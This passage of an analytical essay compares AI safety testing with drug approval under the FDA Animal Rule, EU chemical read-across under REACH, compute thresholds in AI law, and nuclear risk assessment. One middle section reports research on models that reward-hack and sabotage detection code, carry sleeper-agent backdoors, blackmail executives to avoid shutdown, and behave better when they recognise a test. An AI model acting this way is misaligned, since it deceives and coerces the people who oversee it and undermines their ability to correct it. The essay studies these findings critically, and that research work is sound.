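The rule relaxes only the requirements for showing that a product works. The company must still show that it is safe in people, usually by giving it to healthy volunteers. This leaves a gap, since nobody can safely test in people how the drug interacts with the poison. The company must also plan a field study and carry it out if an emergency makes one feasible and ethical. If the study fails to confirm the benefit, the FDA can withdraw its approval after a hearing. Patients must receive a notice, before they take the product if possible, explaining that the evidence of its effectiveness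 comes only from animals.

### How tecovirimat met the criteria

Tecovirimat is a treatment for smallpox, which killed about a third of the people who caught it. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may legally keep the virus, but the US government worries that someone could release a hidden stock or build the virus from scratch.

Merchlinsky, Albright and colleagues report in *The development and approval of tecoviromat (TPOXX®), the first antiviral against smallpox* that the drug's mechanism was fairly clear. Some virus particles inside an infected cell gain an extra membrane, which lets them leave the cell and spread through the body. Tecovirimat blocks a viral protein needed to add this membrane. The virus still multiplies inside cells, but it spreads slowly enough for the immune system to catch up. When researchers grew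 a related virus with the drug until resistance appeared, every resistant strain had a mutation in the gene for that protein. The gene is very similar in all viruses of the smallpox family.

Finding an animal that could stand in for a smallpox patient was harder, because in nature the virus infects only people. Researchers injected it into macaque monkeys. A dose of 100 million infectious units killed fewer than half of them. A dose ten times as large killed all of them, but they died of forms of the disease that were rare in people. A drug trial at the lower dose would have needed very large groups of monkeys, and a trial at the higher dose would have tested the drug against the wrong form of the disease.

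The researchers therefore used substitutes for both the virus and the patient, infecting monkeys with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus. The monkeys received the virus directly into the bloodstream, had a rash after about four days and were close to death after about ten. FDA's *Drug Trial Snapshot* reports that in three studies where treatment began four days after infection, 15 of 17 monkeys on tecovirimat survived, and none of the 16 on placebo did. It also reports that 16 of 18 treated rabbits survived, compared with none of the 10 on placebo. Delay reduced the benefit, and only three of six monkeys survived when treatment began on day six.

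Choosing a human dose took several steps, since nobody could measure drug levels in a smallpox patient:

1. Infection did not change the level of the drug in animals' blood, so researchers assumed that healthy volunteers were a fair guide to patients.
2. They found that the benefit depended mainly on the lowest level between doses, because even a brief dip might let virus escape from cells.
3. Monkeys needed higher levels than rabbits, so the FDA based the human dose on monkeys.
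4. It settled on 600 milligrams twice a day. At that dose, the lowest levels in people were four to eight times those in monkeys that had received the full benefit.

In the main safety trial, 359 healthy adults took this dose and 90 took a placebo. The side effects were mostly mild, such as headaches and nausea. The FDA approved the drug in July 2018.

### What happened in people

Monkeypox virus also infects people, causing the disease now called mpox. Outbreaks from 2022 onwards let doctors run randomised trials of tecovirimat. By then the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had authorised it for both smallpox and mpox, largely because of the animal studies. The EMA's *Assessment report* (2026) reviews four trials with results. Three dealt with clade II, the milder type of the virus, and the fourth, PALM007, dealt with clade I.

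| Trial | Patients randomised | Measure | Tecovirimat | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | 597 | Median time until all lesions had scabbed or healed | 7 days | 8 days |
| STOMP | 412 | Estimated share whose lesions had resolved by day 29 | 83% | 84% |
| UNITY | 480 | Median time until new skin covered all lesions | 17.5 days | 17.6 days |
| PLATINUM-UK | 35 | Median time until all lesions had scabbed or healed | 6 days | 6 days |

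None of the trials found a significant benefit. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the STOMP trial also found no clear improvement in pain or in clearing the virus. PLATINUM-UK had planned for 500 patients but was far too small to be conclusive on its own.

The PALM007 trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo is the closest match to the animal studies because both involved clade I virus. Patients on the drug healed at a rate 13% higher than patients on placebo, but the plausible range was from 3% lower to 31% higher. CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients* reports that five patients died in each group.

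In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency's medicines committee recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox, a disease in which they could test it. The European Commission made this binding on 29 May, according to the agency's *Tecovirimat SIGA*. The drug is still authorised for smallpox, in which doctors can't test it.

There is a reasonable argument for this. Patients in the trials began treatment a median of six to nine days after their first symptoms, when most already had lesions. In mpox the amount of virus in the blood has usually peaked by then, so a drug that stops the virus from spreading may have little effect. A newer study in monkeys supports the idea. Treatment two days after infection greatly reduced lesions, treatment on day five helped less, and treatment on day nine or 13 made no difference. Doctors might well start treatment sooner in a smallpox emergency,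 because they would be looking for cases.

The studies also measured different outcomes. The main animal studies counted deaths, while the trials mostly measured how long skin took to heal. PALM007 had too few deaths to detect a moderate effect on survival.

Late treatment doesn't explain everything, though. The monkeys that benefited on day four already had a rash, so the presence of lesions alone doesn't mean it is too late to treat. Patients in PALM007 who started within four days of symptoms seemed to heal faster, but the difference was not statistically significant and came from an unplanned analysis. In STOMP, the results for early treatment slightly favoured placebo. The European Medicines Agency's *EMA recommends restricting use of Tecovirimat SIGA* calls late treatment a plausible explanation, but the agency's full assessment found no convincing evidence that earlier treatment works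 in people.

The dose is also in dispute. CIDRAP reports that drug levels in PALM007 were lower than expected and that 35% of patients fell below the minimum effective level between doses. The EMA's assessors thought drug levels were similar to those in healthy volunteers. But CIDRAP also notes that patients with higher levels did not heal faster.

Timothy Wilkin, a doctor who also worked on STOMP, wrote that PALM007 should "inject a note of caution" into approvals under the Animal Rule. He is right. The trials provide little evidence about smallpox patients who receive the drug early, but the monkey results poorly predicted what happened in people infected with the same virus, which makes it harder to rely on those results for smallpox. Keeping the drug for smallpox is still sensible because it appears safe and there are few alternatives.

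### Stand-ins for a dangerous AI

AI researchers can't let a model sabotage a real hospital to find out whether it would, so they use two kinds of stand-in. Some researchers train a model to have a known flaw, then study where the flaw comes from and what removes it. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2023) called such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Other researchers place a capable model in a simulated situation without modifying it.

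In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a flawed model, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by cheating. On a coding task, for example, a model might make the program exit early so that the scoring system records a pass. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

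The researchers first gave a model documents that described such cheats. They then trained it by trial and error on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide bad aims behind a good answer.

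The researchers also tested remedies. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training instructions saying that cheating is acceptable in this case, worked better. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

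In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in simulated situations. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for an invented company. It read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such case in real use.

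### The experiments against the FDA's criteria

The FDA wrote the Animal Rule for antidotes, so applying it to these experiments is an inference. The rule best fits tests of a remedy, such as inoculation prompting, because the FDA already knows that nerve gas is dangerous and asks only whether the antidote works. It fits the blackmail experiment less well, because that experiment tests whether there is a danger at all.

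MacDiarmid and colleagues have a plausible explanation for their result. A model's training text includes a lot about cheats, so learning to cheat may push the model towards the rest of a cheat's character. Inoculation prompting is good evidence for this, because it left the amount of cheating almost unchanged and altered only what the cheating implied about the model's character. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar effect. Training a model to write insecure code made it hostile on unrelated subjects, but not when the training requests said that the code was for a security class. The blackmail result is harder to explain. A threat of replacement made blackmail more likely, but that finding doesn't show whether the model was protecting itself or finishing a story whose ending seemed obvious.

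**More than one species.** Results from 16 models may not be stronger evidence than results from monkeys and rabbits. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may share a quirk that has little to do with real danger. They may be more like 16 breeds of dog than 16 species. Anthropic's reward hacking study used one company's models and training tasks. Related experiments have produced broad misalignment in other developers' models, but usually by training on bad examples rather than by letting a model discover that cheating is rewarded.

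Sabotage of working code is a relevant endpoint because it is close to the harm people care about, although an attempt may not get past a reviewer. A model's written statements about its goals are a surrogate endpoint. The blackmail emails are in between, because sending one would be harmful in real life but the victim and the company were invented.

**Dose.** The nearest counterpart to choosing a human dose is the step from a small model to a large one. For tecovirimat, researchers could measure the same thing in monkeys and people, the lowest drug level in the blood, and they knew that it went with survival. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI. Size alone is a poor guide, and it may work against a remedy. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Safety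 training often failed to remove this behaviour, and it persisted most in the largest models. A developer that tested a remedy only on small models could therefore be badly misled. (Carrying results from one model to its successor raises similar problems.)

Neither experiment would clearly pass, and dose is the weakest point for both. But the FDA's other demands would be easier to meet in AI than in medicine. Researchers cannot infect patients with smallpox to test a drug, but a developer can apply inoculation prompting to a full-sized model, check for side effects such as more cheating in ordinary use, and keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude, so a field study is already possible. In place of the FDA's notice to patients, the developer would state plainly that the evidence for a safety measure comes from stand-ins.

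### The comparison with talking apes

Some critics doubt that simulated situations support the conclusions researchers draw from them. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, make this case about research on "scheming". An AI system schemes when it secretly and strategically pursues aims that its developers don't share. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

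Those attempts first produced striking stories, such as that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers took this as a new word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then reviewed films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was mostly copying or responding to signs his teachers had just made, after which enthusiasm and funding declined.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming. They think researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a clear theory of what scheming is and what would count against it. They want experiments with stated hypotheses and proper comparison conditions, and more careful language about what a model "wants", though they don't argue that AI is harmless.

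The criticism of anecdotes applies less to the two Anthropic experiments, which both counted behaviour over many runs and changed one condition at a time. Inoculation prompting is a particularly good comparison because the explanation predicted a result that could easily not have appeared. Hubinger and colleagues also argued in 2023 that researchers should build flawed models to test theories about how flaws arise, rather than debate them.

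Another reply is that motives matter less to a regulator than to a psychologist. A blackmail email does the same damage whether the model sent it to survive or because it was imitating a thriller. This is a good answer to the complaint about human traits, but predicting how often the behaviour will occur outside the test still requires knowing what causes it. A model that is protecting itself might send such an email anywhere, including in an ordinary office where a model imitating a thriller may never do so.

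### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave very differently if it knows it is being tested, whereas a monkey in a drug trial doesn't know, and knowing wouldn't affect its survival. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have ranked the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

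Lynch and colleagues measured how much this might matter. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. Suppose a model with those two rates recognises a test nine times out of ten. The test would then record blackmail in

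0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1% ≈ 11% of runs,

about a fifth of the rate when the model believes the situation is real. This is only an illustration, because the model's stated conclusion may not be what changed its behaviour.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. If a scene is obviously staged, the model may act out the part the scene seems to call for, much as Nim responded to his teachers. An artificial test may therefore overstate the danger when the result is bad and understate it when the result is good.

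Stand-in tests are least reliable for evaluating remedies. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive or secretly break rules. Covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement, though it is not known how much, may therefore disappear in real use.

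Researchers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work, or they can weaken a model's internal signs that it recognizes a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can also try a test on a model that was deliberately given a flaw. If the test misses the flaw, a clean result from that test is weak evidence about other models.

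## Scaling the data demanded, and borrowing data from similar products

If two substances have nearly the same structure, a company may be able to use data on one to predict how toxic the other is, a method called read-across. European chemical companies rely on it heavily because EU law requires safety data on thousands of substances, and more data as a company's output grows. The EU's rules for AI work in a similar way, although this comparison is an inference. A developer has more duties if it trained its model with more computing power, and fewer if the model resembles one that has already been assessed.

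### No data, no market

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), puts the burden of proof on industry. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, and the tonnage determines how much data the company must submit. Labcorp's *Understanding Annexes VII-X*, a guide from a testing company, summarises the additional requirements for the higher tonnage bands.

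| Tonnes a year | Main additions at this band |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical and chemical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, poisoning by a single dose, short tests on water fleas and algae |
| 10 or more | A 28-day study of repeated doses in animals, a screening test for harm to reproduction, more mutation tests, a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | A 90-day study, a study of harm to unborn young, long-term tests on aquatic life, tests of whether the substance builds up in living things |
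| 1,000 or more | Further long-term studies, such as birth defects in a second species and effects on soil organisms |

Some long-established substances in the lowest band need only the physical and chemical data. According to the Council of the EU's *Regular REACH requirements* (2025), the safety report can cover only the hazard assessment if the substance turns out not to be hazardous. Otherwise the company must also assess exposure.

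At 100 tonnes or more, a company that lacks one of the longer studies sends ECHA a proposal to do it and waits for a decision before testing. The law treats tests on vertebrate animals as a last resort. A company whose output reaches the next tonnage band must tell ECHA immediately what further information the company needs.

Tonnage is a rough measure of exposure, because the more of a substance a company sells, the more people are likely to breathe it in or get it on their skin. It doesn't measure toxicity, since a few kilograms of nerve agent are far more dangerous than a thousand tonnes of chalk. But it tracks what companies can afford. A 90-day animal study is a minor cost for a product that sells by the thousand tonnes, but could make one that sells by the tonne unprofitable.

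REACH counts tonnes per company, which makes tonnage a weaker guide to exposure. If ten companies each import 90 tonnes of a substance, 900 tonnes enter the European market, but none of the companies has to propose a 90-day study. New substances also tend to enter the market in small amounts. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that companies registered 424 new substances requiring hazard data between 2022 and 2025, 74% of them in the lowest tonnage band.

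Registration is also much easier to get than a drug approval. ECHA first checks only that the file is complete, and the company can normally start selling about three weeks later. The agency examines the quality of the data afterwards, and only for some registrations.

### What a company must show

The legal conditions for read-across are in Annex XI of REACH, which the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021) reworded. The substances must have similar structures, and because of this their properties must be likely to be similar or to follow a regular pattern. They might share the part of the molecule that does the reacting, for example, or break down into the same products. The borrowed result must also

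- be good enough for labelling the substance or assessing its risk
- cover the main things that the normal study would have measured
- come from an exposure about as long as in the normal study, or longer, where duration matters.

A company therefore can't normally use a 28-day study of a similar substance in place of a 90-day study of its own. Annex XI is even stricter about nanoforms, which are versions of a substance made of extremely small particles. Even if two nanoforms consist of the same molecule, the company has to give some further reason for treating them alike.

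ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) sets out how the agency's experts judge a claim. They first check that they know what both substances are, including their impurities, and that the company has documented its argument. Then they look at the type of claim. An analogue claim applies data from one tested substance to one untested substance, while a category claim covers a larger group.

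Either way, the company needs a hypothesis about why the prediction should work. It can argue that both substances turn into the same compound in the body, or that the body is exposed to different compounds that act in the same way. For a category, the experts also ask whether the effect gets stronger or weaker across the group. These distinctions produce six scenarios (two for analogues and four for categories), each with its own list of points to check. The expert grades each point on ECHA's scale from 1 ("not acceptable") to 5 ("acceptable with high confidence"). The experts repeat this assessment for every property the company wants to predict.

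ECHA treats structural similarity as necessary but not sufficient, and it doesn't do extra research to strengthen a company's weak argument. A company can make its case more easily with a worst-case argument, which shows that the tested substance is probably more harmful than the untested one. If so, any error in the prediction overstates the untested substance's harm.

### The trouble with hexane

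Pentane, hexane and heptane are solvents whose molecules are straight chains of five, six and seven carbon atoms. In the 1960s and 1970s, workers who used glue containing hexane, many of them shoemakers, developed numbness and weakness in their hands and feet. In a study published in 1980, Takeuchi and colleagues had rats breathe one of the three solvents, at the same concentration, for 12 hours a day over 16 weeks. Hexane severely damaged the rats' nerves, but pentane and heptane had no such effect.

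Hexane differs because the body converts it into 2,5-hexanedione, a compound that damages proteins in nerve fibres. The body doesn't produce harmful amounts of any similar compound from pentane or heptane. A company that had tested those two and assumed that hexane fell somewhere in between would have called it safe for nerves. ECHA guards against this mistake by requiring an explanation that covers breakdown products as well as the original molecules.

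### How often read-across succeeds

Read-across is the most common alternative to a new test. According to CIRS Group, it accounts for 24.4% of ECHA's database, compared with 31.9% for experimental studies, about half of which are older than REACH. Companies use it most often in place of long and expensive studies, such as those on cancer and reproduction.

ECHA has published decisions on 1,538 of the testing proposals that companies submitted between 2008 and August 2023. Those proposals contained 304 read-across hypotheses, and ECHA accepted 49% of them. It was significantly more likely to accept hypotheses about groups of substances than those based on a single analogue, presumably because a pattern across several tested substances is less likely to be a coincidence.

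ECHA can approve a testing proposal without accepting the read-across in it. In such a proposal, the company typically offers to test some substances and apply the results to others. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* (Ball et al., 2016) examined an earlier set of 388 testing proposals. Of these, 81 used read-across, and ECHA approved 50 of the 81 at least in part. The paper notes that in many decisions ECHA reminded the company that this approval did not extend to the read-across. Once the company had the results, it still had to check whether the substances were as similar as it had thought.

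The examples also show why ECHA judges each property separately. In one case, the agency let a company use data on a similar substance in place of a 90-day study in mammals, but not in place of a study of earthworms. In another, it rejected such data for the 90-day study but accepted them for a study of harm to unborn young, on condition that further data on how the body handled the substances supported this.

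EFSA (2025), drawing on the work of Ball and colleagues, lists the usual reasons for rejection, including poor documentation, uncertainty about what the substances are, a weak hypothesis and a lack of good supporting data. These are mostly failures to prove similarity rather than proof of a difference, so some of the rejected claims were probably right. The company still has to do the test because it bears the burden of proof.

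Borrowing data within a group of similar substances doesn't remove the need for testing. Cefic (2020), the European chemical industry's association, reported from a pilot project that 30–50% of the longer studies for a category of high-tonnage substances typically have to be done on the registered substances themselves.

ECHA wrote its published framework mainly for its own experts, but *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* notes that people recognised from the outset that it would also influence how companies built their arguments. That should improve the documentation and organisation of those arguments, but won't necessarily make them sounder.

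### Registered, but incomplete

For years, ECHA's checks have found missing data. In 2016, 168 of 183 new checks led to requests for more information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that 214 checks in 2025 led to 208 requests. The agency received 241 replies that year, some to older requests, and judged 70% sufficient.

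These figures overstate how bad the average registration is. JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* notes that the checks in 2024 concentrated on registrations that might have gaps. But where ECHA finds gaps, they are large. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) counts 1,198 decisions between 2021 and 2025 that asked for 6,693 further items, an average of between five and six per decision. By then, ECHA had checked about a third of registrations above 100 tonnes.

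In practice, then, a company can sell a chemical for years on incomplete data. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own files would risk the same outcome and have less time to correct it, though this is also an inference.

The European Commission had been planning to overhaul REACH since 2020. Its scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025, and in April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that there would be no proposal. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) says this rules out a duty to register polymers for now. The Commission can still change the technical annexes without a vote in the European Parliament, and might use that power to demand more data in the lower tonnage bands. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups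 opposed it.

### Computing power instead of tonnes

Lawmakers who wanted to scale AI developers' duties needed a measure as easy to count as tonnes, and they chose the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model.

| Rule | Operations in training | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²³ | Transparency duties and compliance with copyright law |
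| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and to keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Disclosure duties, heavier for large companies |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the two EU thresholds and lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the higher one. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The 10²⁵ figure creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut.

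Tonnage and computing power measure different parts of risk. Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, so REACH requires more data about a substance when more people are likely to come into contact with it, whether or not it is toxic. Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is closer to hazard, so a huge model that nobody outside the company has used is above the AI Act's threshold, while a small one with 100 million users may be below it. The Act partly makes up for this by letting the Commission designate a model that is below the threshold, based in part on how widely the model is used, including whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

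Critics doubt that computing power is a good measure even of capability. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that its relationship to risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better training data and methods let small models outperform older, larger ones. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or improve a finished model's results by giving it longer to work on each question. A model's training total includes little or none of the computing power that these two techniques rely on.

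The effect is quite large. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the EU's higher threshold. Two years is three halvings, so a developer could then match it with an eighth as many:

4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8 = 5 × 10²⁴

This is half the threshold, and the new model would escape the presumption while being just as capable as the old one.

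A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs who drafted the safety rules in the EU's code of practice for these models said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. They warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ might soon cover more companies than that. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass it with models well behind the frontier. The same threshold can therefore miss harms from efficient small models and raise false alarms about ordinary large ones. The Commission has the power to change the threshold.

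Defenders of the thresholds mostly accept these faults. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that computing power works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't by itself decide what precautions a developer must take. Computing power is easy to measure, and it rises with cost, so companies above the threshold can generally afford the tests. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before training begins. Tonnage lacks this advantage, because a chemical moves up a band only once people are already exposed to more of it.

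This is a good defence of a rule that triggers tests, since the tests can correct the filter's false alarms. But they can't reveal the harms of a model that the filter exempts from testing. A regulator therefore also needs another way to select models for testing, such as the Commission's power to designate smaller models.

The larger difference from REACH is in how well the requirements above the threshold are defined. A chemical company that reaches 100 tonnes must provide a 90-day study, and international guidelines describe how to do one, whereas an AI developer that reaches 10²⁵ operations must assess systemic risk, for which there are few standard tests.

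### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly fills that gap. Companies can sign its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

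A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and must run lighter tests at set points throughout the model's life. It can define those points by training compute, user access or the tools the model can use. These tests are closer to the REACH bands than the legal thresholds are, because their timing can depend on exposure as well as capability.

Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers can reuse earlier work in two ways. They need not repeat parts of a model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate". According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can also skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires if they show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model that has already been assessed. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu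 adds that a developer that shows this need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

The code sets several conditions for such a claim. The new model should score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on benchmarks relevant to the risk. The developer should foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm at risk. There should be no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

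This is a form of read-across, though that is an inference. Like ECHA, the code treats each risk separately, and the ban on higher scores resembles a worst-case argument. A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model might well qualify, but a successor that is better at everything usually won't, at least for risks that grow with capability.

The benchmarks are the weak point. Chemists have a fairly good theory of how structure affects toxicity, and ECHA still wants an explanation when they compare two structures. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so under the code, the results of quick tests determine whether a developer can skip a slower, more independent test. Annex XI wouldn't let a short exposure test replace a long one in this way. Two models with the same score on written questions about hacking may still perform very differently when each has a week and a set of tools.

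Small differences can also accumulate when each product is compared only with the one before it, as can happen when the FDA clears a series of medical devices this way. Suppose a regulator compared each AI model only with the previous one and ignored increases in risk of up to 3%. After ten versions, the risk could have risen by 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Requiring every new model to be compared with a fully tested one would prevent this.

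### A developer asks to reuse its tests

Suppose a developer has thoroughly tested Model A and wants the results to count for its successor, Model B. The developer trained B with three times as much computing power and redid the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. B can answer questions in a chat window, as A did, but it can also browse the web, run code and work unattended for two days. Applying ECHA's approach to this invented example is an inference.

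The developer would have to show:

1. exactly which versions of A and B it means, with their tools and filters, and that the tests were of that version of A
2. every difference between the two, and why each one doesn't matter for the hazard in question
3. a reason why A's result should predict B's, preferably with evidence that similar predictions held for earlier pairs of models
4. that the tests of A lasted as long, and gave it as much freedom, as people will give B
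5. results from a smaller set of new tests on B that agree with the prediction.

It would have to make this case separately for each claim.

| Claim about Model B | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves can't easily copy it | Mostly accept | The evidence is about the company's servers and staff. B may attract more determined thieves, though. |
| The separate filter on users' requests still works | Accept after a check | The filter hasn't changed, but B can also take in instructions from web pages that the filter never sees. |
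| It gives novices no more help with biological weapons than A did | Reject | B is more capable, so A's result isn't a worst case. |
| It refuses dangerous requests as reliably as A | Reject | The developer redid the training that produced the refusals. |
| It won't undermine its overseers during long tasks | Reject | A never did long tasks, and no accepted explanation links A's behaviour to B's. |

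The third claim would fail even if risk had risen smoothly from one model to the next. Annex XI allows interpolation within a group, such as estimating a value for hexane from pentane and heptane, but even interpolation can go wrong, as it does for hexane. Predicting the risk of a more capable successor is extrapolation, because the successor is outside the range of everything the developer has tested.

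The tools matter for the same reason nanoforms do. Even if B had been the same trained model as A with a browser attached, the developer would have had to argue separately that the browser made no difference.

Bad results from model A are easier to apply to a similar model B than good ones. If A gave novices dangerous help, a cautious regulator would assume that B does too until the developer showed otherwise. Samwald and colleagues apply similar reasoning to incidents. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can oblige a signatory to review its own safety framework, even if its own models have had no such problems.

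For many claims, the developer would gain little by borrowing data. Suppose A produced no dangerous answers in 30,000 automated tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. The developer doesn't know how B compares, so it allows for B being up to ten times worse, much as the EPA divides a safe dose in animals by ten. This gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for B. But 3,000 tests of B with no dangerous answers would give the same limit without assuming anything about how similar the models are, and a developer can run that many short tests in hours.

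Chemical companies have a stronger reason to borrow data, because every new study may kill animals and can take months. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trial with human volunteers, such as the one in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. A developer could reasonably ask to reuse the results of such a trial for a smaller model that scored lower on every relevant test. For B, the developer would need to either run a new trial or apply the safeguards that a bad result would require.

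## Calculating accidents that have never happened

An AI developer that can't reuse an old test can usually run a new one. Nuclear engineers can test a pump repeatedly, but they can't melt down reactors to measure how often meltdowns happen. They can't rely on operating records either, because meltdowns must be so rare that a country's plants may run for decades without one. Engineers therefore calculate an accident's frequency from the frequencies of the failures that lead to it, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The legal standard for American plants is older than this method and contains no number.

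### Adequate protection

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a plant can have a licence only if it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress didn't define the phrase, and the NRC has never defined it numerically. Instead, the agency writes detailed rules, on everything from the reactor's containment building to the training of its operators, and presumes that a plant that follows them all is adequately safe. The company applying for the licence has the burden of proof, and the standard is "reasonable assurance", which a federal court held in 1976 to be less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

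In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, which had also upheld the EPA's order on leaded petrol, held that the NRC must secure adequate protection whatever the cost and may weigh cost only when it asks for more safety than that. The case concerned a 1985 rule that let the NRC order changes to already licensed plants only if they would bring a substantial gain in safety and be worth their cost. The court struck the rule down because it could have let cost influence what counted as adequate. It also wrote that adequate protection almost certainly does not mean zero risk. The NRC rewrote the rule to separate changes needed for adequate protection from those that go beyond it. In 1989 the same court upheld the new version and let the agency go on deciding what is adequate case by case.

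Because no fixed number defines adequate protection, the required level can change when engineers learn something new. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. A year later the NRC ordered every American plant to keep equipment that could cool the fuel through a long loss of power. It classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, though the same plants had counted as adequate in 2010. This classification meant that the NRC didn't have to show that the benefits were worth the cost.

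The NRC's 1986 policy statement sets two numerical safety goals, which are not law. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the first goal is a risk of no more than 5 in 10 million a year.

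Nobody could observe a rate that low around a single plant. In 1990 the NRC therefore endorsed a more practical benchmark, that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that rate, the United States, with about 95 reactors, could expect about one such accident a century. Core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anybody, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in.

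### How the calculation works

The engineers start with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches at every safeguard into success and failure. Some paths through the tree end safely and others end in core damage. To estimate how often a safeguard fails, they draw a fault tree, which breaks the failure down into valve faults, switch faults and operators' mistakes for which there are records. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path, then add the results for all the paths that end in core damage.

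Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and two safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If their failures are independent, the frequency of core damage by this path is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

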